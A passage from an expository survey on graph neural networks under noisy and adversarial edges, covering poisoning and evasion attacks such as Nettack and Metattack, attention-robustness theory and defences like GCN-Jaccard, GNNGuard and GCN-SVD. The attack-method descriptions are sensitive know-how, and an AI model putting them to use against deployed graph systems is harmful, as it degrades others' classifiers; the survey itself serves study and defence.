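Hassan and Arifuzzaman, in *Learning on Incomplete Graphs*, deleted edges before training, so their models could adapt. They tested GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, deleting 0% to 100% of the edges in steps of 10%. Models trained on randomly thinned graphs kept 90.4% of their original accuracy on average across all levels, and 82.0% at levels above 70% deletion. Pubmed tolerated deletion best, which fits the earlier finding that an MLP does almost as well as a GCN on that dataset.

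In 2025, Coşkun and colleagues added 40% more edges to synthetic clusters with no visible loss, whereas the house graph had lost more than half of its score at 25%. How much noise a GNN can tolerate depends on the graph and the task as much as on the model, so no single level applies to GNNs in general.

### Attacks as optimisation problems

An attacker replaces the random choice of edges with a search. Let A be the original adjacency matrix, A′ the changed one, and Δ the budget, meaning the number of edges the attacker may add or remove. The attacker looks for

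$$\max_{A'} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(A', X)\big) \quad \text{with at most } \Delta \text{ changes between } A \text{ and } A'$$

Here f is the GNN, θ* its trained weights, and L_atk a number that grows as the predictions get worse. The timing of the attack determines which graph the weights come from:

$$\text{evasion: } \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(A, X)\big) \qquad \text{poisoning: } \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(A', X)\big)$$

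In an evasion attack, the model's weights are fixed, so the attacker can compute the effect of any change to the graph by running the model. In a poisoning attack, every change to the graph also changes the weights, so the attacker would have to retrain the model to find out exactly what one added edge does.

The goal can be local or global. A local attack aims at one node v with true class y. If z_c is the model's predicted probability for class c, a common attack loss is

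$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}} = \max_{c \neq y} z_c - z_y$$

A node's margin here is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class, so the node is misclassified when the margin is above zero. A global attack tries to lower accuracy across all nodes, so its objective sums a loss over them.

A graph with 2,485 nodes has about 3.1 million pairs of nodes, and an attacker can flip any pair by adding the missing edge or removing the existing one. With a budget of 1,014 flips, there are far too many combinations to try them all.

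Attackers may also not know the model. Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the graph and the training labels but not the trained GNN. The attacker trains a substitute, called a surrogate, and chooses edges that cause errors in it, hoping that the same edges will also cause errors in the real model.

### How the main attacks choose edges

Nettack, which Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann introduced in 2018, is a local attack. Its surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the non-linearity between layers, so its scores for all nodes are $\hat{A}^2 X W$, where $\hat{A}$ is the normalised adjacency matrix. With $W$ fixed, an edge flip affects the target's scores only through one row of $\hat{A}^2$, which is quick to update. Nettack computes the attack loss for each candidate flip, makes the best one, and repeats until the budget runs out. It rejects flips that would visibly distort the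 graph's degree distribution.

Metattack, which Zügner and Günnemann introduced in 2019, is a global poisoning attack. It treats the entries of the adjacency matrix as if they were settings of the training process, and asks how a small change in each would affect the attack loss after training. To answer this, it differentiates through the training steps of the surrogate, which gives a gradient g for every pair of nodes. A positive g for an unlinked pair means that adding the edge should increase the loss, and a negative g for a linked pair means that removing the edge should. Both cases fit into one score:

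$$\text{score}(u,v) = g_{uv}\,(1 - 2A_{uv})$$

Metattack flips the pair with the highest score, retrains the surrogate and recomputes the gradients. The attacker does not have the test nodes' labels, so one version uses the surrogate's predictions instead. Zhu and colleagues chose this version because it is the most destructive.

Both methods are greedy, adding one flip at a time without planning the whole set together. In 2019 Xu and colleagues proposed relaxing the edges instead. Each pair gets a number between 0 and 1 for how far to flip it, so an edge can be 30% present. The attack loss is then a smooth function of these numbers, and gradient steps can adjust all of them at once to increase the loss. After each step, the method corrects the numbers to keep each between 0 and 1 and their sum within the budget. At the end it treats them as probabilities, draws several sets of whole flips,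 and keeps the most harmful set that the budget allows. Unlike a greedy method, it can reduce the weight of a pair that looked promising early on.

All of these methods become impractical on large graphs if they keep a number for every pair of nodes. The ogbn-arxiv graph has about 14.3 billion pairs, and one four-byte number for each would take 57 gigabytes. In 2021 Geisler and colleagues avoided this by working on a random block of pairs at a time. Their method takes gradient steps on the pairs in the block, keeps those that gained weight, and replaces the others with new random pairs. Memory use then depends on the block size, not the square of the number of nodes.

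They also changed the loss for global attacks. A standard training loss keeps rising as a wrong prediction gets more confident, so an attack that maximises it can waste edges on nodes that are already misclassified. Their loss concentrates the budget on nodes that are still classified correctly but are close to the decision boundary. With these changes they attacked graphs more than 100 times larger than those in earlier work.

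### Why attacks mostly join unlike nodes

When Zhu and colleagues let Nettack change one edge per target, 99.3% of its effective changes on Cora and all of those on Pubmed and Citeseer were additions. On all three graphs, every effective change lowered homophily.

A simplified example explains both patterns. Take a node with four neighbours in a graph with seven classes, where 80% of neighbours share its class and the features identify the class perfectly. Counting the node itself, its own class has 1 + 3.2 = 4.2 votes out of 5, and each other class has 0.8/6 = 0.13. The lead of the right class over any one rival is

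$$\frac{4.2 - 0.13}{5} = 0.81$$

Adding a neighbour from the rival class and deleting a same-class neighbour each take one vote off the difference. The addition raises the total to six, so the lead falls to 3.07/6 = 0.51, while the deletion lowers the total to four, so the lead falls only to 3.07/4 = 0.77. One addition therefore does about six times as much damage as one deletion. An attacker also has many more additions to choose from, because the node has only about three same-class neighbours to lose but could be connected to thousands of nodes from other classes. Adding a same-class neighbour or deleting a cross-class one would increase the lead, so an attacker would do neither.

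Zhu and colleagues prove a version of this for a two-layer linear GNN, on a graph where all nodes near the target have the same degree and mix of neighbours. If the graph is homophilous, the attack loss rises only when a change makes the target's surroundings less homophilous. They also prove that changes to the target's own edges do more damage than changes further away.

Lowering a graph's homophily does not always reduce a GCN's accuracy. Ma, Shah and colleagues added cross-class edges to Cora in a regular pattern, which lowered its homophily but ended up improving the GCN's accuracy.

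The theory allows for exceptions on graphs with low homophily, where adding a same-class edge can hurt if both nodes have many neighbours and same-class edges are rare enough. In a five-class graph, for example, if the target has 10 neighbours and the second node has 20, the share of same-class edges would have to be below about 8%. Such exceptions did not occur in the experiments, because Nettack almost always connected the target to nodes with only one or two edges. A GCN gives such nodes more weight, as the small example at the start showed.

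In those experiments, only 50% of the effective changes on FB100 and 65% on a patent citation graph joined nodes of different true classes. On both graphs, however, all of the effective changes joined nodes that a GCN had assigned to different classes on the clean graph. The attack sometimes linked the target to a node of the same true class that the GCN had misclassified. The attack depends on how the model represents a node, which usually agrees with the node's true class on homophilous benchmarks.

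### Random and adversarial edges at the same budget

Zhu and colleagues also tested these attacks with larger budgets. The table shows accuracy on Cora when the attack comes before training. Nettack could make as many changes per target node as that node had edges, and its rows show accuracy on the target nodes only. Metattack could change 20% of the edges, and its rows show accuracy on the whole test set.

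| Setting | GCN | GraphSAGE | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target nodes, clean graph | 82.8% | 82.2% | 64.4% |
| Target nodes, Nettack | 18.3% | 36.7% | 64.4% |
| Test set, clean graph | 83.1% | 82.2% | 64.6% |
| Test set, Metattack at 20% | 32.0% | 54.7% | 64.6% |

Under either attack, both GNNs would have done better without any edges. GraphSAGE was damaged less than the GCN, probably because it keeps a node's own features separate from those of its neighbors, so changes to the edges can't alter them.

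In the test by Zhu and colleagues, Metattack at 20% lowered the GCN's accuracy on Citeseer from 75.3% to 49.4%, a loss of 26 points. In the test by Yan and colleagues, random edges lowered a GCN's accuracy by 2 points at 10% and 6.5 points at 30%, so the loss at 20% would probably have been about 4 points. The gap is large, but the two studies also used different splits and training settings, and Zhu and colleagues changed the graph before training while Yan and colleagues changed it afterwards.

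Metattack did much less damage when Zhu and colleagues added its edges after training instead of before, with most models losing less than two points on average. Metattack selects edges for their effect on training, so they do little to a model that has already learned from the clean graph. A global attack that searches against the fixed weights might still find other edges that do more damage. Nettack's edges worked both before and after training. On Pubmed, they left the GCN with 5.6% accuracy on the targets in both cases.

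The contextual stochastic block model allows a comparison in which only the choice of edges differs. Take two equally common classes, features with μ = σ = 1, and nodes with four neighbours, each of which has the node's own class with probability 0.8. The classifier averages over the node and its neighbours and puts its boundary at zero. If a node has d neighbours and m is the number of same-class ones minus the number of others, the classifier is right with probability

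$$\Phi\left(\frac{1+m}{\sqrt{d+1}}\right)$$

Averaging this over the possible values of m gives 88.9% accuracy on the clean graph, compared with 84.1% from the features alone. Changing two or four edges per node has the following effect:

| Change | 2 edges per node | 4 edges per node |
|---|---|---|
| Delete edges at random | 85.4% | 84.1% |
| Add edges at random | 84.1% | 80.5% |
| Add edges to the other class | 68.0% | 43.5% |

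Adding two random edges per node cancels the whole benefit of using the graph but does no further harm. Two cross-class edges per node lower accuracy by 21 points, more than four times the loss from random edges. A real attacker could do more damage by not adding edges to nodes that are already misclassified or too hard to change.

This example has only two classes, so half of the random edges join nodes of the same class. On Cora, only 18% do. The earlier table shows that at a 20% budget, the share of same-class edges is 70% with random edges and 67% with only cross-class edges. A difference of three points can hardly explain a loss of 51 points of accuracy, so how the edges are distributed must matter more than how many are cross-class.

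Random edges are spread across both the nodes and the wrong classes. At a 20% budget on Cora, about 44% of nodes receive no new edge and only 5% receive three or more. If a node with four neighbours gets four random edges, it then has on average 3.9 neighbours from its own class and 0.7 from each of the six others, so its own class is still by far the most common. An attacker can connect all four edges to a single wrong class, which gives the node an average of 4.1 neighbours from that class and 3.2 from its own. A useful control in any attack experiment would be to add random cross-class edges at the same budget. The gap between this control and the attack would show how much of the damage comes from placement.

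A model's ranking under random noise may also not predict its ranking under attack. In Yan and colleagues' insertion test, APPNP lost more accuracy than any other model, 26.5 points at 50% insertion. Under Nettack on Citeseer it lost only 12 points, from 68.3% to 56.1%, while the GCN lost 52. The comparison is weak because Yan and colleagues' results varied between runs, but the reversal has a plausible explanation. APPNP spreads predictions over long distances, so noise anywhere in the graph can reach a node. It also always mixes in the node's own prediction, which limits how much an attack through immediate neighbours can affect a single target.

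### Whether random insertion resembles natural noise

Random insertion makes every unlinked pair equally likely to become a false edge. Natural errors often concentrate on a few nodes, as when a sticky bait protein picks up many false partners. Such errors did more damage in Coşkun and colleagues' tests, so in this respect tests with random edges probably underestimate the harm.

In other respects, tests with random edges may overestimate the damage done by real noise. Two proteins in the same complex often have related functions, so an edge between them may well help a model that predicts function, even if they never touch. A random edge would usually join unrelated proteins. Fox and Rajamanickam also tried more local noise, adding edges only between nodes within two or three steps of each other. The score fell below 50% at about the same noise level as it did without that limit. Local noise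 is therefore not always milder, though their task depends on exact structure and gives nearby nodes different labels.

The usual test also leaves the features and labels intact. *Training Robust Graph Neural Networks by Modeling Noise Dependencies* (In et al., 2025) argues that this is unrealistic because errors in features can cause errors in edges and labels. In a hypothetical example, an online shop gives a product the wrong description. Customers then find it in the wrong searches and buy it together with unrelated products, and an employee who relies on the description files it under the wrong category. The features, edges and label are now all wrong but consistent with each other. Correct features can expose a false edge in a random insertion test, but the wrong features in this example would make it look genuine.

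In and colleagues built datasets that simulate such chains of errors. Simulation is hard to avoid because a real noisy graph seldom comes with a clean copy to measure the loss against. Kabal and colleagues found that removing unsupported statements from graphs extracted from text could make predictions worse, a result that noise curves from clean benchmarks would not have predicted.

If a database grades its edges by strength of evidence, one can still roughly measure the damage by training one model on all the edges and another on only the well-supported ones. The second graph is also smaller, so the comparison needs a third model, trained on an equally large random sample of all the edges. In the curated yeast data, this sample would contain about 10,000 of the 200,000 pairs. If the model trained on well-supported edges outperforms the one trained on the random sample but not the one trained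 on the full graph, the well-supported edges are better on average, but the doubtful ones still contain information that the model can use.

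## When node features can reveal a bad edge

Harmful edges mostly join nodes that differ, so one way to find them is to compare the features of the two nodes each edge connects. Jaccard and cosine filters do this before training and delete edges whose nodes are too dissimilar. Graph attention is a softer version that keeps every edge but lets the model give some neighbours less weight. Both approaches need features good enough to tell a bad edge from a good one, and such features may also be enough to classify the nodes without any edges.

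### How graph attention weights neighbours

In a GCN, a neighbour's weight depends only on degrees. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, replaced these fixed weights with weights that the model computes from the features. For a node v and each neighbour u, the model computes a score $e_{vu}$. A softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

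$$\alpha_{vu} = \frac{\exp(e_{vu})}{\sum_{k \in N(v)} \exp(e_{vk})}, \qquad h'_v = \sum_{u \in N(v)} \alpha_{vu} W h_u$$

Here N(v) contains v and its neighbours, and h′ is the new representation before any non-linear step. In the original graph attention network (GAT), the score is

$$e_{vu} = \text{LeakyReLU}\left(a_1^\top W h_v + a_2^\top W h_u\right)$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are trained vectors, and LeakyReLU shrinks negative numbers without changing their order. This score has a weakness. The first term is the same for all neighbours of v, so the second term alone decides how they rank, and it doesn't depend on v. If a class A neighbour outranks a class B neighbour for one node, it does so for every node, including those in class B. The model therefore can't favour same-class neighbours for both classes at once, although running several attention calculations in parallel partly compensates.

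Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, introduced GATv2, which fixes this by moving the trained vector outside the non-linear function, so the ranking can depend on both nodes. They added random edges to two datasets before training, and GATv2 lost accuracy more slowly than GAT as the noise increased.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues analyse a simpler rule for nodes with a single feature centred on zero. The score is t if two nodes' features have the same sign and −t if they don't, so a same-sign neighbour gets $e^{2t}$ times the weight of an opposite-sign one. The rule is plain averaging when t = 0, and it effectively deletes every edge between nodes with opposite-sign features when t is very large.

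In the small example at the start, two bad edges lowered the plain average for node v from 0.84 to 0.31. Attention with t = 1 raises the average to 0.75, which recovers most of the loss. But suppose v's own value had been −0.2 instead of 0.2. The plain average would be 0.26, which still has the correct sign, but attention would give the two bad neighbours most of the weight and produce an average with the wrong sign, −0.47.

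### Classes that are far apart, and classes that overlap

*Graph Attention Retrospective* (Fountoulakis, Levi and colleagues, 2022) shows when attention can separate same-class from cross-class edges in the CSBM. This depends on μ/σ, the distance of each class mean from zero divided by the standard deviation of the noise.

In the easy regime, μ/σ grows faster than $\sqrt{\log n}$, where n is the number of nodes. A small two-layer attention function then separates all the cross-class edges from the same-class edges with high probability. The weights of cross-class edges become negligible, and the model classifies every node correctly even if half of the edges are cross-class. But a linear classifier that ignores the graph, and is therefore unaffected by bad edges, also classifies every node correctly here. For a graph the size of Cora, this requires a μ/σ of about 4, at which features alone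 misclassify about one node in 30,000.

In the hard regime, the classes overlap, and no attention mechanism that uses only the features of an edge's two end nodes can separate same-class from cross-class edges. Fountoulakis, Levi and colleagues prove that any such mechanism misclassifies at least a fraction 2(1 − Φ(μ/σ))² of the cross-class edges, which is 5% when μ = σ. The bound is loose, because if p = q, the best possible rule compares signs and misclassifies 27%.

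They also prove that when μ/σ stays bounded, the original GAT gives nearly uniform weights to most neighbours of almost every node. "Nearly uniform" means equal up to a constant factor, so one neighbour could still have twice the weight of another. Such a difference can greatly affect accuracy, as the next example shows.

Even if every cross-class edge is removed, so that each node averages only over its own class, the remaining noise still causes errors when the class means are close enough together. In the earlier CSBM example, perfect removal gave 99.9% accuracy, which still means about ten errors in a graph of 10,000 nodes.

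Attention can also fall back on a node's own features, which is more useful for noisy graphs. In the two-layer function, no neighbour can score higher than the node itself. Scaling up all the scores therefore concentrates the weight on the node and on neighbours that look like it, until the output always has the same sign as the node's own feature. Setting all scores to zero gives plain averaging instead. So attention can always match the better of plain averaging and a linear classifier on the features, and it beats plain averaging when the graph is useless. Suitable weights therefore exist, but training still has to find them. When Yan and colleagues added edges to Citeseer, the GAT lost more accuracy than the GCN.

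### Keeping only neighbours with the same sign

If each node in the CSBM with μ = σ = 1 and 16 neighbours per node averages only the neighbours whose feature has the same sign as its own, the average also has that sign. A classifier with its boundary at zero then gives the same answer as it would from the node's own feature, so its accuracy is 84% whatever the graph looks like. The table compares this with plain averaging and with a mild form of attention that counts same-sign neighbours double.

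| Same-class edges | Plain average | Same-sign neighbours count double | Only same-sign neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97% | 96% | 84% |
| 67% | 84% | 90% | 84% |
| 60% | 72% | 85% | 84% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 84% |

Compared with plain averaging, pruning raises accuracy by 12 points on the graph with 60% same-class edges and lowers it by 13 points on the graph with 80%. The two methods are equally accurate at 67%, where plain averaging is also as accurate as using the node's own feature alone. This point is higher when nodes have fewer neighbours, so pruning then does better than plain averaging on a wider range of graphs.

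Counting same-sign neighbours double works nearly as well as the better of pruning and not pruning at 80%, and better than both at 67% and 60%. It does worse than pruning only when the edges contain little or no information. Unlike pruning, it lets a strong majority of neighbours outweigh a node's own misleading feature. At 60%, though, a model that keeps the node's own feature separate from the unpruned average does slightly better, with about 88%.

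The homophily of the pruned graph is a poor guide to accuracy here. Pruning raises the share of same-class edges from 60% to 80% in one graph and from 80% to 92% in the other, yet accuracy falls in the second. The remaining bad edges are concentrated on the 16% of nodes whose own feature has the wrong sign. In the graph that started at 60%, only 22% of the edges that such a node keeps lead to its own class, compared with 89% for the other nodes. Anyone who cleans a graph by comparing features should therefore judge the result by accuracy on held-out nodes.

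### What more features, layers or labels change

The 84% ceiling arises because a single number both selects the neighbours and determines the sign of their average. With many features, different features can do these two jobs. *Graph Attention Network for Node Regression on Random Geometric Graphs* (Laha, Liu and Austern, 2026) takes this approach for a model that predicts a number instead of a class. In its random graphs, genuine edges join nodes whose true features point in similar directions, other edges are random, and the model receives only noisy features. The model uses half of the features to choose which neighbours to keep, averages the other half over those neighbours, and then swaps the halves. This keeps the noise that affected the selection out of the average. Comparing nodes on many features is also more reliable than comparing a single sign, because it adds up weak evidence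 from each feature.

Laha and colleagues prove that this method can reach the lowest possible error even if random edges outnumber genuine ones. If a node has roughly $n^\alpha$ genuine edges and $n^\gamma$ random ones, and the features contain as much noise as signal, the method works as long as

$$\gamma < \alpha + \frac{1-\alpha}{8}$$

For α = 0.5 and a million nodes, this means about 1,000 genuine edges per node and up to about 2,400 random ones, ignoring logarithmic factors. When random edges dominate, a GNN that averages over all neighbours can do no better than the best prediction from the node's own noisy features alone, however many layers it has.

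In tests on three real graphs with added random edges, the method had a lower error than a GCN on nodes with many neighbours, and a trained GAT did better still. These tests favour methods that compare features, because Laha and colleagues first trained the features to predict the edges and then generated the target values from those features.

Several layers can help by reducing the noise in the features before the model compares nodes. In the 80% graph, one round of plain averaging raises the share of nodes with the correct sign from 84% to 97%. A sign comparison afterwards would misjudge roughly 6% of cross-class edges instead of 27%. In the 60% graph, the same step lowers the share to 72% and makes the comparison worse, so this only works if the graph is already fairly good.

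Ma, Zhang and colleagues prove a general version for graphs in which p is a fixed multiple of q. Their guarantee that a single attention layer classifies every node correctly requires μ/σ to grow faster than $\sqrt{\log n}$. If the early layers use plain averaging and the later ones use attention, growth faster than $\sqrt{\log n}/\sqrt[3]{n}$ is enough. In a simulation with 3,000 nodes, a four-layer network of this second kind classified every node correctly once μ/σ reached about 0.4. Each node had nearly 200 neighbours, which makes averaging unusually powerful.

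Labels are another source of evidence. The model uses them during training to learn which features distinguish the classes, and a labelled neighbour's class is known even if its features are misleading. If all 16 neighbours in the 60% graph had known labels, a majority vote would be right for 79% of nodes, compared with 72% for the average of their features. Combining the vote with the node's own feature would give about 90%.

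### Structure noise and feature noise

Ma, Zhang and colleagues compare attention with plain averaging by defining two kinds of noise:

$$\text{structure noise} = \frac{p+q}{p-q}, \qquad \text{feature noise} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

Structure noise is 1 if all edges join nodes of the same class and grows without limit as p approaches q. They summarize their result as showing that attention helps when structure noise exceeds feature noise and hurts when feature noise is greater, but their proof covers only the extremes.

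At one extreme, structure noise grows without limit while feature noise shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{\log n}$. One attention layer then changes the ratio of signal to noise in the features from μ/σ to

$$\frac{\mu'}{\sigma'} = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{pe^{t} - qe^{-t}}{\sqrt{pe^{2t}+qe^{-2t}}}\cdot\frac{\mu}{\sigma}$$

This ratio increases with t, so stronger attention is always better. But in this regime the features alone are enough to classify every node, so attention outperforms a GCN but not an MLP. At the other extreme, structure noise stays bounded while feature noise grows without limit. Comparisons between node features are then mostly random, so a larger t lowers the ratio. Plain averaging works better here because it still benefits from the informative edges.

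Between these extremes, comparing the two noise values is not a reliable way to decide whether to use attention. With μ = σ and 80% same-class edges, structure noise is 1.67 and feature noise is 1, so attention should help according to the summary. Yet sign pruning, the strongest form of attention, lowers accuracy from 97% to 84%. The comparison also leaves out the number of neighbours, which strongly affects how well plain averaging works. Ma, Zhang and colleagues offer only conjectures for the intermediate cases.

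Their tests on real data, which added Gaussian noise to the node features of Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, partly agree with the theory. A two-layer GAT was more accurate than a GCN when there was little noise and less accurate when there was more. A hybrid that used plain averaging in the first layer and attention in the second stayed accurate at every noise level tested.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues tested GATv2 on ogbn-arxiv, varying the noise in both the edges and the node features. Attention helped considerably when the edges were noisy and the features were good. When the edges were good and the features were noisy, GATv2 did about as well as a GCN, although the theory predicts that it would do worse. The theory assumes a fixed attention rule, whereas GATv2 learns its own. At the nodes with the most neighbours, they found that GATv2 had learned nearly equal weights, which made it close to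 a GCN.

*Gating and Learnable Temperature for Graph Attention Mechanisms* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, gives the model a direct way to make this adjustment. They divide all scores in a layer by a trained number, the temperature, before the softmax. A higher temperature makes the weights more equal. The learned temperature generally rose as they added noise to the features of Cora, Citeseer and ogbn-arxiv. The benefit on the original datasets was mixed, with accuracy rising from 80.8% to 81.4% on Cora but falling from 78.9% to 77.9% on ogbn-products.

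The results without the temperature show how much attention helps on graphs with no added noise. Pokec is a social network, and ogbn-mag is a graph of academic papers.

| Dataset | GCN | GAT | GATv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.8% | 80.8% | 80.5% |
| Citeseer | 69.2% | 68.6% | 68.4% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 71.1% | 71.4% | 71.6% |
| ogbn-products | 77.5% | 78.9% | 79.8% |
| Pokec | 67.1% | 71.1% | 75.2% |
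| ogbn-mag | 42.4% | 50.1% | 51.8% |

Attention helped little on the citation graphs but a lot on Pokec and ogbn-mag, where few edges join nodes of the same class. Those gains need not come from suppressing bad edges, since edges between classes can also be informative. The lack of a gain on Cora and Citeseer fits what *A Regularized Attention Mechanism for Graph Attention Networks* (2018) reported, that a trained GAT gave almost equal weights to the neighbours of most nodes in these two graphs.

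### Independent evidence about an edge

Many graphs contain information about their edges, such as the number of experiments that support a protein interaction or the size of a payment. This information is especially valuable if its errors are unrelated to those in the node features.

In the 60% graph of the CSBM example, sign pruning keeps 73% of the same-class edges and 27% of the cross-class ones. An edge score unrelated to the node features that kept the same shares would also leave a graph in which 80% of edges are same-class, with the same number of edges, but averaging would then give about 91% accuracy instead of 84%. Accuracy is higher because the score's mistakes are spread evenly over the nodes, while those of sign pruning fall mostly on nodes whose features are already misleading.

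Fountoulakis, He and colleagues (2022) analyse attention that relies only on such edge features in *On Classification Thresholds for Graph Attention with Edge Features*. If the edge features are clean enough to separate the two kinds of edge, the distance between class means needed to classify every node correctly does not depend on how close p and q are. For plain averaging, the required distance has an extra factor of (p+q)/|p−q|, which is 5 in a graph with 60% same-class edges. If the edge features are noisy, this factor also applies to attention, which then has no advantage over plain averaging for classifying every node correctly. As with the earlier theorem, this result does not rule out gains when some errors are acceptable.

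Fountoulakis, He and colleagues also ran tests on five real datasets, each time separating one class from all the others. On Cora's first class, attention put 5.3% of its weight on cross-class edges, compared with 5.8% for plain averaging. Results on the other datasets were similar, and neither method was consistently more accurate. These tests show little about independent evidence, because the datasets had no real edge features and the researchers substituted half of the node features. Attention also had little room to improve, since plain averaging already put so little weight on cross-class edges.

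If p and q differ enough, a model can also judge edges without looking at the features, because the pattern of connections alone reveals the two classes. But a graph that a model relearns purely from the features cannot add information that the features lack.

### How far these results carry over

The classification theorems assume two classes of about equal size, Gaussian features, and dense graphs, in which the average number of neighbours grows at least as fast as (log n)². For Cora, (log n)² is about 62, while the average paper has fewer than four neighbours. For ogbn-arxiv, the figures are 145 and 14. The comparison is rough because the assumption allows any constant factor, and Fountoulakis, Levi and colleagues expect similar results for sparser graphs. But averages over four neighbours vary far more than averages over 62, so the exact thresholds are not reliable for a graph like Cora.

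A less obvious assumption is that features and edges reflect the same classes. *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) identifies a mismatch between the two as a separate cause of failure. In a shopping graph, for example, product descriptions might mainly reflect brand, while joint purchases reflect how products are used. Removing edges between products with dissimilar descriptions would then discard many edges that help predict use, even if the descriptions contained no errors.

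The CSBM also treats noise in features and edges as independent. The wrongly described product in the example from In and colleagues violates this assumption. An attacker can violate it deliberately by connecting the target to nodes of another class with similar features. The guarantees for random edges do not cover either case.

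## Removing edges by a fixed rule

The simplest way to clean a graph is to score every edge with a formula chosen in advance, delete the edges with bad scores, and run an ordinary GNN on the rest. Such rules take little compute and are easy to inspect. Unlike later learned filters, they don't use labels to identify which edges help the prediction, so they work only when the formula's assumption fits the graph.

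*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) sorted 49 published defences by how they work. The most cited include GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard, which compare the two nodes an edge connects, and GCN-SVD, which uses the whole graph.

### GCN-Jaccard

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, noticed that attacks mostly link a target to nodes with different features. In one example from Cora, Nettack attacked a paper with three neighbours. It removed a link to a similar paper and added links to two papers that had no listed words in common with the target. GCN-Jaccard deletes links of this sort before training. It measures similarity with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features that both nodes have, divided by the number that at least one of them has:

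$$J_{uv} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{11} + M_{10} + M_{01}}$$

$M_{11}$ is the number of features that both nodes have, $M_{10}$ is the number that only the first has, and $M_{01}$ is the number that only the second has. Features that neither node has are excluded. In Cora, the features are 1,433 listed words and each paper contains only a few of them, so counting the words missing from both would make almost any two papers look alike.

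Suppose paper u contains 20 of the listed words and paper v contains 15, of which three are the same. Together they use 32 different words, so J = 3/32, or 0.094. A third paper, w, shares no words with u, so it scores 0. A threshold of 0 keeps the edge from u to v and deletes the one from u to w, while a threshold of 0.1 deletes both. The threshold cannot be raised much without deleting edges between similar papers, because the "similar" neighbour in the Nettack example scored only 0.113.

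A threshold of 0 also leaves many bad edges in place, since two papers need only one shared word to stay connected. If all words were equally common, two unrelated papers with 20 words each would share at least one about a quarter of the time. The real figure is higher because some words are much more common than others.

The rule needs a single pass over the edges, which added 7.5 seconds to training on Cora and 3.8 on Citeseer. Its only setting is the threshold, which Wu and colleagues set to 0. They tested the rule on 40 target nodes per graph. After Nettack, a GCN classified 2.5% of the targets correctly on each graph. With the rule, it classified 60% correctly on Cora and 77.5% on Citeseer. Without an attack, average accuracy barely changed, from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer. These averages leave out runs below 75% on Cora and 65% on Citeseer, so they can't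 show whether pruning made failed runs more common.

### GNNGuard

Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, moved the comparison inside the GNN and repeated it in every layer. For a node v and each neighbour u, GNNGuard computes the cosine similarity $s_{vu}$ of their current representations. It then turns the similarities into weights:

$$\alpha_{vu} = \frac{s_{vu}}{\sum_{k} s_{vk}} \cdot \frac{N}{N+1}, \qquad \alpha_{vv} = \frac{1}{N+1}$$

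The sum runs over v's neighbours, and N is the number of neighbours with nonzero similarity. If a node has three genuine neighbours, with similarities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and a false one with 0.1, the node's own weight is 1/5 and the neighbours' weights are 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.05. In a plain average, the false neighbour would have a weight of 0.20.

Next comes pruning. The weight of an edge usually differs between its two directions, because each node divides by its own total. A small trained function combines the two weights into one score, and GNNGuard sets the edge's weight to zero if the score is below 0.5. Finally, to keep the graph from changing abruptly between layers, it blends the result $\hat\alpha$ with the weight from the layer before:

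$$\omega^{(k)}_{vu} = \beta\,\omega^{(k-1)}_{vu} + (1-\beta)\,\hat{\alpha}^{(k)}_{vu}$$

GNNGuard learns β, which lies between 0 and 1, during training. Its similarity measure and cut-off stay fixed, so Mujkanovic and colleagues class it as rule-based. The running time it adds grows in proportion to the number of edges, as does the GNN's own running time.

A neighbour's weight depends only on how similar it is to the node relative to the node's other neighbours. If all four neighbours in the example had a similarity of 0.05, each would get a weight of 0.20, as in a plain average. The pruning step has to remove bad edges from such a node. In Zhang and Zitnik's tests on part of ogbn-arxiv, a GCN attacked with Nettack classified 23.5% of the targets correctly without a defence, 35.0% with the new weights but no pruning, and 42.5% with the full GNNGuard.

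### GCN-SVD

The third rule ignores whether the two ends of an edge are alike. Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues, in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, published in 2020, used the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes the adjacency matrix as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. GCN-SVD keeps the r strongest:

$$A_r = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each $u_i$ and $v_i$ is a list with one number per node, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the pattern they form. Strong patterns mostly describe large, densely linked groups. Nettack's changes all surround one node, and Entezari and colleagues found that these changes mainly affected the weak patterns. They applied the same step to the feature matrix.

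The main setting is r, the number of patterns kept. Entezari and colleagues gave Nettack d + 2 changes for a target with d neighbours, so a node with seven neighbours gets nine changes. A set of n edges that meet at one node has a largest singular value of √n, which is √9 = 3 for this attack. If $\sigma_r$ is larger than 3, the attack should fall among the discarded patterns. The argument is approximate because attack edges also change the stronger patterns slightly. Entezari and colleagues tried r = 5, 10, 15 and 50 and reported results for 10, which worked best.

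On Citeseer, Nettack lowered the share of correctly classified targets from 83% to 2%, and the rank-10 approximation raised it to 64%. On a version of Cora, the attack lowered the share from 82% to 1%, and the approximation raised it to 59%. Without an attack, the approximation lowered accuracy from 83% to 80% on Citeseer, from 82% to 76% on Cora and from 90% to 84% on a graph of political blogs.

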